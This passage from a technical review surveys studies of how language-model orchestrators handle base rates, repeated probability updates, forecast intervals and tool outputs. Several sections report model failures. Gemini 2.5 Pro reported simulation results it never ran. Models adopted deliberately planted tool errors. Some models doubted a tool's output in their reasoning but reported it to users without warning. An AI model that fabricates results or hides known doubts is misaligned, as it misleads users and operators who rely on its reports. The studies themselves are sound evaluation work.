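The last experiment put both tasks into one conversation, with 840 conversations per model. The model first learned that either a man or a woman had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated who was the pilot and who was the flight attendant. It then answered unrelated trivia questions before rating Person X's claim about the surgeons. Claude's median rating was 1 on all four scales and GPT-4o's was 2, compared with 3 to 4 for people.

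Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned a use of base rates that they had just made themselves. The models' own numbers weaken the charge. If no nurse performs surgery, a man and a woman who both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, so "equally likely" is the correct answer under Bayes' rule and Person X is wrong. The same reasoning applies to the pilot problem, since the models nearly always assumed that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control.

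Person X is right if some nurses perform surgery, but the man is only slightly more likely than the woman to be a doctor. Suppose two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women are doctors, and doctors are 50 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. The probability of being a doctor is then 99.0% for the man and 96.2% for the woman. The models' disagreement with Person X therefore followed from the extreme assumption that nurses never perform surgery. Their harsh ratings are harder to justify, since Claude gave the claim the lowest possible scores for fairness and justness every time, although it is at worst slightly inaccurate.

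A more direct test for orchestrators would have a model review a risk score that uses sex or age as a predictor. It would also need newer models, since these versions date from August 2024 and February 2025.

### Revising an estimate over time

An orchestrator that follows a case for hours or days has to update its estimate repeatedly, using each estimate as an input to the next. Filbry and colleagues tested repeated updating with the game of twenty questions, in which a model guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. They checked each model's probabilities against its own judgments of the individual answers, because there is no external right answer for how likely it is that an otter "swims", for example. The two soon diverged when models didn't use reasoning, but Gemma-4-31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke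 and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title through a similar comparison.

Other studies find that models update roughly correctly but unreliably. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence to seven models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, over several turns of a conversation. Larger models updated better, but their estimates only occasionally matched the correct ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that in games where players hide information from each other, models' updates start out approximately Bayesian but get worse as the game goes on. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) finds that models' estimates often got worse after they received extra information.

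*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, which used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. It did this once from the current record alone and once with its own previous assessment added. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its visible reasoning turned off.

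Showing the model its previous assessment made its estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Seven other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same tendency to varying degrees.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's record fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate, to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. The increase was 24.5 points in a separate group of patients, where the question was whether they would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

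Whether 26 points is too much or too little depends on what the supplied figure means. Suppose it is a genuine prior, based on information that is not in the current record. Bayes' rule then multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of the record:

| Likelihood ratio of the current record | Posterior from 10% | Posterior from 90% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 10% | 90% | 80 |
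| 9 | 50% | 98.8% | 48.8 |
| 25 | 73.5% | 99.6% | 26.0 |
| 81 | 90% | 99.9% | 9.9 |

The 26-point shift should have been much closer to 80 points, because Qwen3-8B extracted very little information from these records and should therefore have relied mostly on a genuine prior. Its AUROC was 0.545, barely better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A 26-point shift would be right if the record were strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 25 in either direction.

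However, if the supplied figure adds no information to the record, the model should not shift its estimate at all. A model's own earlier estimate plausibly adds none. The assessments were six hours apart and the record covered the past 24 hours, so most of the measurements behind the earlier estimate would still have been in the record. Giving that estimate extra weight counts the same evidence twice, much like applying a base rate to a score that already includes it.

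The model did neither. On average, its estimate moved about three points for every ten-point change in the supplied figure, as if it were averaging that figure with its own view. In about 30% of cases, raising the supplied figure at some point lowered the new estimate, which is wrong on both readings because Bayes' rule never allows it when the evidence is fixed.

Zeng and Zhang also changed the evidence while holding the earlier assessment fixed. They made the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen and need for extra oxygen worse or better by matched amounts. A strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, but a matching improvement lowered it by 26.

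Part of this gap is justified. From a starting risk of 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability by 49 points, while equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers it by 25. Equal changes in a measurement may also have different implications for the patient. For example, a seven-point fall from normal blood oxygen is alarming, but a seven-point rise may be impossible.

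To account for starting risk, Zeng and Zhang divided each change in the model's risk estimate by the largest change possible in that direction. Worsening still had more effect than improvement when the change in the patient's condition was moderate or strong. For strong changes, this held even among the patients with the lowest starting risk, where equal likelihood ratios would produce the opposite pattern. So the model probably did lower its estimates too little in response to signs of recovery, though the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

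### Remedies and their results

When the numbers are available, the best-supported remedy is to have the model work through the steps. In Li and Rui's experiment this took a one-word change, and in Filbry and colleagues' the reasoning was built in. Working through the steps doesn't supply a missing base rate, as GPT-4o's shifting estimates of Adam's field showed.

Language models can calculate more when they can run code. Filbry and colleagues built a harder version of their protein worlds, in which no formula gives the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. Given access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the ideal reasoner. An orchestrator that can run code can use the same approach to correct for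 base rates, if it has the right inputs.

Replacing percentages with counts of cases, which psychologists call natural frequencies, helps people combine base rates with new evidence. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, tested this approach on reasoning models with a children's puzzle. A card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies about this 20% of the time when the card is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. The task is to work out how likely the card is to be there when the cat says it isn't. In 100 cases, the cat says this in 18 of the 90 where the card is there and 9 of the 10 where it isn't, so the card is there in 18 of 27 cases, or two-thirds. The models didn't count cases unprompted, and did so only inconsistently when prompted. The experiment used only one puzzle, so it remains unclear whether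 counting makes a model more accurate.

General instructions to be rational have helped little. Models improved only modestly when Bini and colleagues told them to think like a rational investor. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on evidence presented by a prosecution or a defence. The models' updates were roughly Bayesian by default, but prompting them to follow Bayes' rule did not eliminate the remaining deviations.

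In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that prompts warning models about bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgment problems that includes base-rate neglect. They used older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Adjusting the internal activity of two open models worked better, reducing biased answers by 26% to 32% across the kinds of bias they studied. But when applied to judgment problems, this method lowered one of the two models' scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points.

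Zeng and Zhang also tried two prompts on Qwen3-8B, and neither made its results significantly more accurate. Telling the model to assess the current evidence before looking at its earlier estimate reduced the pull of that estimate by 1.4 points. Warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error.

Zeng and Zhang had more success with a fixed rule outside the model. The rule compared estimates made with and without the model's earlier assessment. It kept the estimate made with the assessment only if changes in the patient's measurements pointed in the same direction as the difference between the two. When the rule required at least two more measurements for the change than against it, the share of harmful revisions among those that affected accuracy fell from 60% to 47%. But the rule kept only 5.6% of the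 estimates that used the earlier assessment, and the results were on average no more accurate than estimates from the current record alone.

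## How language models handle forecasts and error bars

A forecaster that predicts a quantity usually returns a central estimate with a prediction interval, and the right action can depend on the interval's width. Suppose a warehouse can ship 120 orders a day, and two forecasters both predict 100 orders for tomorrow, one with a 90% interval of 70 to 130 and the other with a 90% interval of 95 to 105. If both forecasts are normally distributed, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 30 / 1.645 = 18.2 orders for the first forecast and 3.0 for the second. The warehouse's limit is 1.1 standard deviations above the first forecast's mean and 6.6 above the second's. The chance of exceeding the limit is about 14% under the first forecast and practically zero under the second.

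If hiring an extra worker needlessly costs 100 and being short-staffed costs 1,000, the cost-based threshold is again 9.1%, so the warehouse should hire only on the first forecast. The decision changes when the interval is about 75 to 125. An orchestrator that keeps only the "100" can't distinguish the two forecasts.

The second conclusion holds even if the distribution isn't normal, because if 5% of the probability lies above 105, at most 5% can lie above 120. The first conclusion needs an assumption about the distribution's shape, because the interval alone gives only loose bounds on the chance of exceeding 120. The orchestrator doesn't need that assumption if the forecaster can return the probability of exceeding 120 directly.

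### Intervals that language models produce themselves

An orchestrator without a forecaster has to supply its own interval. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well 11 models do this on 1,000 questions taken from news articles, including one on the size of the 2025 silver shortage. It compared three settings: the model saw only the question, saw the question with some background, or could search about 320,000 older news articles before answering.

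No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, even with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, GLM-4.7 at 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain shortfalls this large, though it could change the order of the top three. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer generations generally did better, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

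Coverage alone would reward absurdly wide intervals, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used the interval score, which charges for width and for misses:

score = (upper bound − lower bound) + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the share of outcomes that the interval may miss, 0.10 for a 90% interval, and a lower score is better. If 110 orders arrive, the interval of 70 to 130 scores 60. The interval of 95 to 105 scores 110, which is 10 for its width plus 20 × 5 for the miss. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms so that questions with answers in the millions don't outweigh questions about percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly on both measures. Its intervals were fairly wide but still missed 32% of the outcomes.

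Coverage was lowest for large quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Intervals were wider when the models' estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Coverage also fell when the prompt did not name a confidence level, from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, so an orchestrator that requests "a likely range" will probably get one that is too narrow.

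A shortfall of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a model predicts 100 orders with a stated 90% interval of 78 to 122. If the interval is accurate and the distribution is normal, the chance of more than 120 orders is 6.7%, which is below the threshold for hiring. If such intervals cover only 75% of outcomes, the chance is 14.8%, and the warehouse should hire.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a larger gap on rough estimation questions, where intervals stated at 99% contained the answer 65% of the time on average. They corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which adjusts them according to how badly earlier ones missed on questions with known answers. An operator with enough past forecasts of the same kind can do the same.

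But language models are not always overconfident. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), five of six models gave 80% intervals that contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the reported effects. The exception was GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, although it was among the better models in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. The results were plausibly better here because the questions expressed every effect in standard deviations, so the models did not have to guess the scale. Coverage on one kind of question evidently does not reliably predict coverage on another.

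### Rewriting a forecast

An orchestrator with a forecaster may still have reason to change the forecast, because the forecaster uses only past numbers, while the orchestrator's input may include news that a factory will close on Tuesday. The least constrained method is to give the language model the forecast and prompt it for a corrected version.

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried this on Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks in which the accompanying text contains information missing from the past numbers. The forecaster represented its uncertainty as a set of sampled futures. In one variant, the language model saw only the median and rewrote it repeatedly, and its rewrites formed the new distribution. This discards the forecaster's own uncertainty. In the other variant, the language model corrected each sampled future separately, which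 preserves much of the original spread.

The table shows the errors with Chronos, a forecaster pretrained on many time series. Chronos's own error was 0.492. The errors are measured with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Lower scores mean better forecasts.

| Language model | Writes its own forecast | Rewrites the median | Corrects each sample |
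|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.396 | 0.515 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.401 | 0.641 | 0.402 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.240 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.110 |

Correcting each sample worked better than rewriting the median for 13 of the 17 language models with Chronos, and for 11 of 17 with another forecaster, Lag-Llama. This favours keeping the forecaster's distribution, although GPT-5.2 was a clear exception with Chronos. Rewriting the median also tended to work better when the text affected the whole forecast or set limits on it. Only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer made Chronos's forecasts worse. The two strongest models gained almost nothing from being given the forecast.

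The score combines accuracy and spread, so a lower error doesn't mean that a revised 90% interval still covers 90% of outcomes. An orchestrator that needs the chance of an outcome exceeding 120 would have to check coverage separately.

### Choosing among the forecaster's own candidates

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to judge candidate forecasts, never to write forecast values. The forecaster generates eight continuations for the next stretch of time. The language model either ranks them by how well they fit the text or marks the text as irrelevant to that stretch, and then the program picks a continuation at random. The forecaster completes the series, and the language model grades the result from 0 to 9. The search runs for 64 rounds, returning more often to branches with good grades, and the program then assembles the final forecast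 from the candidates.

The gains on Context-is-Key were small but consistent. Across four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method cut the error by about 4% to 6% with Chronos and 1% to 4% with TimesFM, another pretrained forecaster. Grading 64 complete forecasts and keeping the best 25 did slightly worse than using the forecaster alone. Results varied widely when the language models reasoned first and then wrote the forecasts themselves. Qwen2.5-7B achieved the lowest error of any method (0.220, against 0.245 for the best search result), but the other three models did 27% to 134% worse than TimesFM alone.

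On the second benchmark, Time-MMD, the reported gains reach 60% with Chronos, but much of that may not come from reading the text. The baseline is an unmodified forecast, a single random sample from Chronos. The search method takes its five best-rated candidates and returns the one closest to the centre of all 64, and a central candidate usually has a lower squared error than a random one. A fair baseline would be the central candidate chosen without a language model. With TimesFM, whose candidates vary less, the gain was about 10%, and removing the language model's ranking lowered the error further, from 0.772 to 0.751.

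The search method's clearest advantage is that it limits the errors caused by misleading text. When Nguyen and colleagues added real but misleading sentences from other tasks to each prompt, the method's error rose by about 2%. Errors rose by about 20% when the language model wrote forecasts directly and 29% when it reasoned first, which left both worse than the untouched forecast. The search method restricts the language model to options the forecaster proposes, which also limits the benefit of useful text. Even if the prompt includes news that the factory will close, the language model can't select a fall to zero unless the forecaster proposes one. Each forecast also took more than 100 language model calls and 80 to 120 seconds.

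### Logged edits to a fixed baseline

A compromise is to let the language model change numbers only through a few permitted operations. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com. The forecasting model TimesFM produces a baseline that the agent can't alter. The agent edits a copy by multiplying, adding to or capping the values in a date range, or by replacing the values on particular days. It must record its evidence and confidence for every edit, and the program can reject edits that conflict or repeat.

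Liao and colleagues tested the system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. They compared its 126-day forecast, which included four holidays, with the unadjusted baseline and with Prophet, a statistical forecaster to which they gave the holiday dates. The table shows the average absolute error in rescaled sales units. The row for ordinary days is derived from the other rows.

| Days | TimesFM baseline | Baseline with agent's edits | Prophet |
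|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3) | 304 | 28 | 241 |
| Spring Festival (9) | 743 | 89 | 509 |
| Qingming Festival (3) | 324 | 169 | 199 |
| Labour Day (5) | 516 | 59 | 188 |
| Ordinary days (106) | 204 | 205 | 153 |
| All 126 days | 260 | 186 | 183 |

The edits removed most of the holiday error and left ordinary days almost unchanged, as they were designed to. The edited TimesFM forecast only tied with Prophet overall because TimesFM was less accurate than Prophet on ordinary days. Applying the same edits to Prophet's forecast might have produced a better result than either.

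The agent mostly looked up sales from the same holiday a year earlier and copied or scaled them. A short program could apply the same rule, but Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with one, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed. The test was also small, covering only one route.

A more basic problem for threshold decisions is that the design's table stores a single baseline value and a single revised value for each day, with no interval for either. The warehouse manager would get a better central estimate from such a system but could not calculate the chance of exceeding 120.

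### When to leave the forecast alone

Without the text, the strongest language models in Ashok and colleagues' study had errors of 0.457 to 0.509, about the same as Chronos at 0.492. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 0.509 to 0.114. The advantage therefore came from the text, and there is little reason to have a language model adjust the numbers when it has no relevant text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), similarly finds no established advantage for language models in extending numerical series. It cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

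The text must also contain information missing from the forecast. If the forecaster already allows for Spring Festival, lowering its figures again counts the holiday twice. Liao and colleagues instruct the agent to check for this and skip the edit if the forecast already includes the effect.

Ashok and colleagues asked models to describe how the text should affect the forecast before producing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 explained the effect correctly and at least halved their error in the affected period on 75% of tasks. Even these models sometimes explained the effect correctly but did not halve their error. An orchestrator's sensible explanation of why it lowered a forecast is therefore only weak evidence that it lowered it by the right amount.

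### Carrying a tool's uncertainty into the answer

An orchestrator can lose the uncertainty in a tool's output even when it passes that output on unchanged. If a classifier assigns 90% probability to one diagnosis and the orchestrator receives only the diagnosis, it may state the matching treatment with complete confidence.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, propose a way to add the two models' uncertainties. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Let Q be the question, C the call to the tool, T the tool's output and A the final answer. The entropy of the answer is then

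H(A|Q) = H(A|Q,T) + H(T|C) + H(C|Q) − H(T|C,A) − H(C|Q,A)

The first three terms are the uncertainty in the answer once the tool's output is known, in the tool's output, and in how the language model calls the tool. The last two subtract what the answer reveals about the output and the call, and are very hard to estimate. They become unimportant in what Lymperopoulos and Sarathy call the strong tool setting. There, the answer practically reveals the tool's output, so H(T|C,A) is close to zero. The question already determines the call, so H(C|Q) and H(C|Q,A) cancel out. What remains is

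H(A|Q) ≈ H(A|Q,T) + H(T|C)

In the diagnosis example, the tool's 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the orchestrator always recommends the treatment that matches the diagnosis it receives, the first term is zero and the answer's uncertainty is also 0.47 bits. Repeating the final step and checking whether the answers agree would suggest no uncertainty.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the sum on invented questions about flower species and diabetes, using a simulated classifier that guessed at random half the time. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 120 test questions on each topic. The paper reports AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one. With answers grouped by meaning, the sum scored 0.68 to 0.85, compared with 0.52 to 0.67 for the language model's final answer alone. The tool's entropy alone scored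 0.64 to 0.81, so most of the useful information was already in the tool's output. In two of the six tests, the sum improved on the tool's entropy by 0.01 or less.

The method needs the tool's probabilities and assumes they are correct, so it would carry over any error from a miscalibrated detector. It is also better suited to deciding which answers need a human check than to choosing an action. Payments with fraud probabilities of 5% and 95% have the same entropy, but at a threshold of 9.1% only the first should go through.

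*From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey from January 2026, notes that most research on uncertainty in tool-using models addresses whether to call a tool, not how to handle uncertainty in what it returns. In September, Lin and colleagues listed newer methods that estimate confidence in tool outputs. They also point out that an agent can be overconfident that it should call a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

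### Whether the width of an interval changes the decision

A simple experiment based on the warehouse example would keep the forecast at 100 and the costs fixed, widen the interval step by step, and check whether the language model starts to hire when the interval reaches about 75 to 125. No published study appears to have done this, so it is an open question whether orchestrators act on the width of an interval they receive.

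*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) is the nearest test. Models chose how much stock a shop should order over 15 rounds, with feedback. In one version, the shop buys an item for 3 francs, sells it for 12 and can't return leftovers. Expected profit is highest when the order has a (12 − 3) / 12 = 75% chance of covering demand. If the item costs 9 francs, the target falls to 25%. Demand ranged from 1 to 300 with a mean of 150, and was either uniform or bell-shaped. The bell-shaped distribution has a standard deviation of 50 rather than about 87, which should move the best order closer to the mean.

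| Unit cost and demand | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs, uniform | 225 | 182 | 176 |
| 3 francs, bell-shaped | 184 | 181 | 170 |
| 9 francs, uniform | 75 | 175 | 169 |
| 9 francs, bell-shaped | 117 | 176 | 158 |

GPT-4 hardly reacted to the change in spread. Its order for bell-shaped demand at the low cost was nearly perfect only because the best order moved to where GPT-4 was already ordering. At the high cost, GPT-4o changed its order in the wrong direction. These are old models, and the experiment changed the shape of the demand distribution as well as its spread.

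GPT-4o could use the spread of demand when the prompt included the formula that connects it to an order. It did far better in that version, where demand was between 901 and 1,200. At the low cost, it ordered 1,126 for uniform demand, where the best order was 1,125, and 1,084 for bell-shaped demand, which was the best order.

Two other papers on the same game report conflicting results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), six older models ordered too little when the cost was low and too much when it was high. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), the models' orders clustered near the optimum. Neither result isolates the effect of spread.

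*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a language model that graded texts and was then shown a prediction interval for each grade. The model tended to become more confident if its grade lay inside the interval. If the grade lay outside, the model sometimes kept it anyway, largely because it could give only whole numbers. When fractions were allowed, it often moved the grade only to the nearest bound, for example from 4 to 4.33 when the interval was 4.33 to 5. It treated the interval as a limit on acceptable grades and did not account for where the grade was most likely to lie.

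In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which candidates to test next, a task where testing uncertain options can help. They favoured low-uncertainty candidates close to ones already in the prompt, and did so more than the statistical methods they were compared with. Access to tools made the models more responsive to uncertainty but did not remove this preference.

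## When the language model adopts a tool's output without weighing it

The simplest thing an orchestrator can do with a tool's output is adopt it, or carry it into the final answer. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the tool or the orchestrator is right more often when they disagree. Suppose a fraud detector classifies 90 of 100 payments correctly, and the orchestrator would classify 75 correctly on its own. If they disagree on 25 payments, the detector is right on 20 of those and the orchestrator on 5, so overruling the detector at every disagreement would reduce the number of correct decisions from 90 to 75.

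The orchestrator can beat 90 only if something helps it find the detector's mistakes. Suppose a warning signal marks six of the 25 disagreements, and the orchestrator is right on four of those six. Overruling the detector on the six payments gains four correct decisions and loses two, for a total of 92. Without such a signal, the orchestrator should adopt every output, because the detector is better and the orchestrator can't tell where it fails. (The calculation treats all errors as equally costly.)

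A high adoption rate therefore shows a fault only if the experiment also shows that the orchestrator had a better option and could have recognised it.

### Following a graph neural network

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) measured adoption with a real narrow model. The task was to sort research papers into 40 subject areas, using a citation network of 169,000 papers. The narrow model was a graph neural network, which classifies a paper from its own features and those of neighboring papers in the citation network. They trained the model, froze it and offered it as a tool to agents running on Qwen2.5, a family of small open language models from 2024.

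The agent could request a predicted subject with a confidence, an anomaly score, and the probability of a link to another paper. According to the tool's description, a higher anomaly score meant the graph network was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make several calls per paper, but in 83% of queries the version with 7 billion parameters made exactly one call and took the predicted subject without requesting the anomaly score.

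Wang and Vemuri divided the test papers into three groups by how many of their neighbours in the citation network shared their subject. The agent gave the same answer as the graph network 97.6% of the time in the first two groups and 99.2% in the third. Only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those the same language model gave from the text alone. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy under different conditions.

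| Neighbours with the same subject | Graph network alone | Agent with graph network | Agent with text only | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Any of the three agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% | 93% |

The agent in the fifth column could look up the known subjects of up to ten neighbouring papers, but could not call the graph network. The last column counts a paper as correct if at least one of the three agents classified it correctly. Accuracy in that column is 12 to 22 percentage points higher than for the agent with the graph network, and Wang and Vemuri treat this difference as accuracy lost to deference.

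That overstates what the agent gave up. It had no access to the neighbours' subjects, so it could not have switched to the method that did better in the third group. The last column also relies on hindsight. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one of them is right 97% of the time, but that doesn't help unless you know in advance which one. The agent's alternative was its own reading of the text, which was less accurate than the graph network in every group, so adopting the graph network's answer was the better default.

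The agent's clearest lapse was not reading the anomaly score. But Wang and Vemuri did not test whether errors are more common when the score is high, so reading it might not have helped.

They did test other signals. One simple rule switched from the graph network to the agent with neighbours' subjects whenever those subjects were uniform enough. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the third group, but lowered it from 29% to 18% in the first and from 44% to 41% in the second, so overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

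A trained rule that also used the graph network's confidence and two other features reached 49.6%. Wang and Vemuri's highest estimate of what any rule could achieve with those features was 53.7%, far below the 65.6% possible with hindsight. The signals they tried did not reveal most of the graph network's failures.

The near-total adoption recurred on a second network, of 11,700 Wikipedia articles, but it is partly specific to Qwen models. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, two other small open models, matched the graph network only 53% and 60% of the time. They were also less accurate, classifying 32% and 36% of the papers correctly, compared with 49% for the graph network alone. In the 47% of cases where Mistral departed from the graph network, the graph network was right 36 percentage points more often (the 17-point difference in overall accuracy divided by 0.47).

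The prompt also instructed agents to call tools before answering, so the experiment shows what they did with a tool's output but not whether they would have called the tool without being told to.

### Tools with planted errors

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools that they had deliberately made unreliable. The tools were a web search for factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model) that summarised documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. None of these is a narrow model that returns a score, so applying the results to detectors is an extrapolation.

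Yang and colleagues replaced the relevant part of each output with an error. In the plausible version, search results might list Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one, and a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer might describe the design as using convolution instead of attention. The code executor's numbers were off by a factor of up to two, and half also had the wrong sign.

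| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted a plausible error | Adopted it where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column covers items that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after receiving the altered search results.

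Models were less likely to adopt some absurd errors. They adopted 56% of arithmetic results with the right sign but only 15% of those with the wrong sign. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%.

A model that calls a calculator may not work out the sum itself, so a tool's error can replace a right answer without the model comparing the two. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when these came from the tool, but 1.8% when the prompt presented the same results as something the user had reported. The models had no tool in the second case, so they had to do the calculation. The same change made little difference for search results, where there was nothing to calculate.

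How much a model should rely on a tool depends on another base rate, the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong. With correct search results, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.7% from memory. At those accuracies, a model that adopted every search result, and was wrong whenever the result was, would still do better with search than without it as long as fewer than about 44% of the results were wrong. On arithmetic, the same models scored 99.8% with a working code executor and 85.7% without one, so the break-even error rate is about 14%. The models had no information about how often their tools failed.

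The highest adoption rate came from a task in which models answered multiple-choice questions about a long document they could not see. They had only a sub-agent's report, with one decisive sentence altered, and they adopted the error 94.7% of the time. Without the report, they chose correctly from four options 40% of the time, so they had little reason to doubt what it said. An orchestrator that receives a fraud score but not the data behind it is in a similar position.

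Errors also compound when a task depends on more than one tool. On tasks that combined a retrieved fact with a calculation, six models scored above 98% when both tools gave correct outputs and 20% to 26% when both gave wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four more capable models on 90 of the questions.

| Model | Adopted a plausible error | Adopted it where the model was right without the tool |
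|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models were more resistant than most of the original 14, but they still gave up a third or more of their correct answers. The sample is too small to rank them. Claude Sonnet 5's figure of 33.3% has a 95% interval of 14% to 55%.

### Doubts that never reach the user

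Some models expressed doubt about a tool's output in their reasoning and then reported it anyway. Full reasoning is available for two Qwen3 reasoning models. In arithmetic runs where the model gave the planted error as its final answer, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 88% of the time and the correct value 73% of the time, compared with 96% and 64% for the larger model. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such answers, and the larger one in 12 of 173.

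The conflict figures include remarks about formatting and rounding, so they overstate how often the models suspected a real error. The figures for the correct value are harder to dismiss. Ashok and colleagues' forecasting models showed a similar gap, describing an effect correctly but not applying it properly.

Across the 14 models, 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained a planted error came with a warning. Most warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the rate was 1.5%. An operator who reads only the final answers would miss almost all of these doubts.

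Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether it had just accepted a correct arithmetic result or a wrong one. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.993 for each of three open models. Using this signal to alter the models' behaviour reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and slightly raised its accuracy, but gave the other two models little or no gain in accuracy.

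### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models: "compare" (check the tool's output against what the model already knows), "verify" (make another tool call if the two conflict) and "disclose" (report any conflict to the user). Each cell gives the share of planted errors the model adopted, followed by its accuracy when the tool worked properly.

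| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

"Compare" reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also led models to reject correct outputs. "Verify" reduced adoption less there and preserved accuracy. Part of the apparent improvement in search came from the models not encountering the planted error on the same questions each time. On matched questions, "compare" reduced adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0.

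The experiment probably understates the value of verification. A second search also returned the planted error, but an independent source could have supplied the right answer. The code executor distorted every result for a given problem by the same factor, though a test calculation such as 2 + 2 would have exposed the fault.

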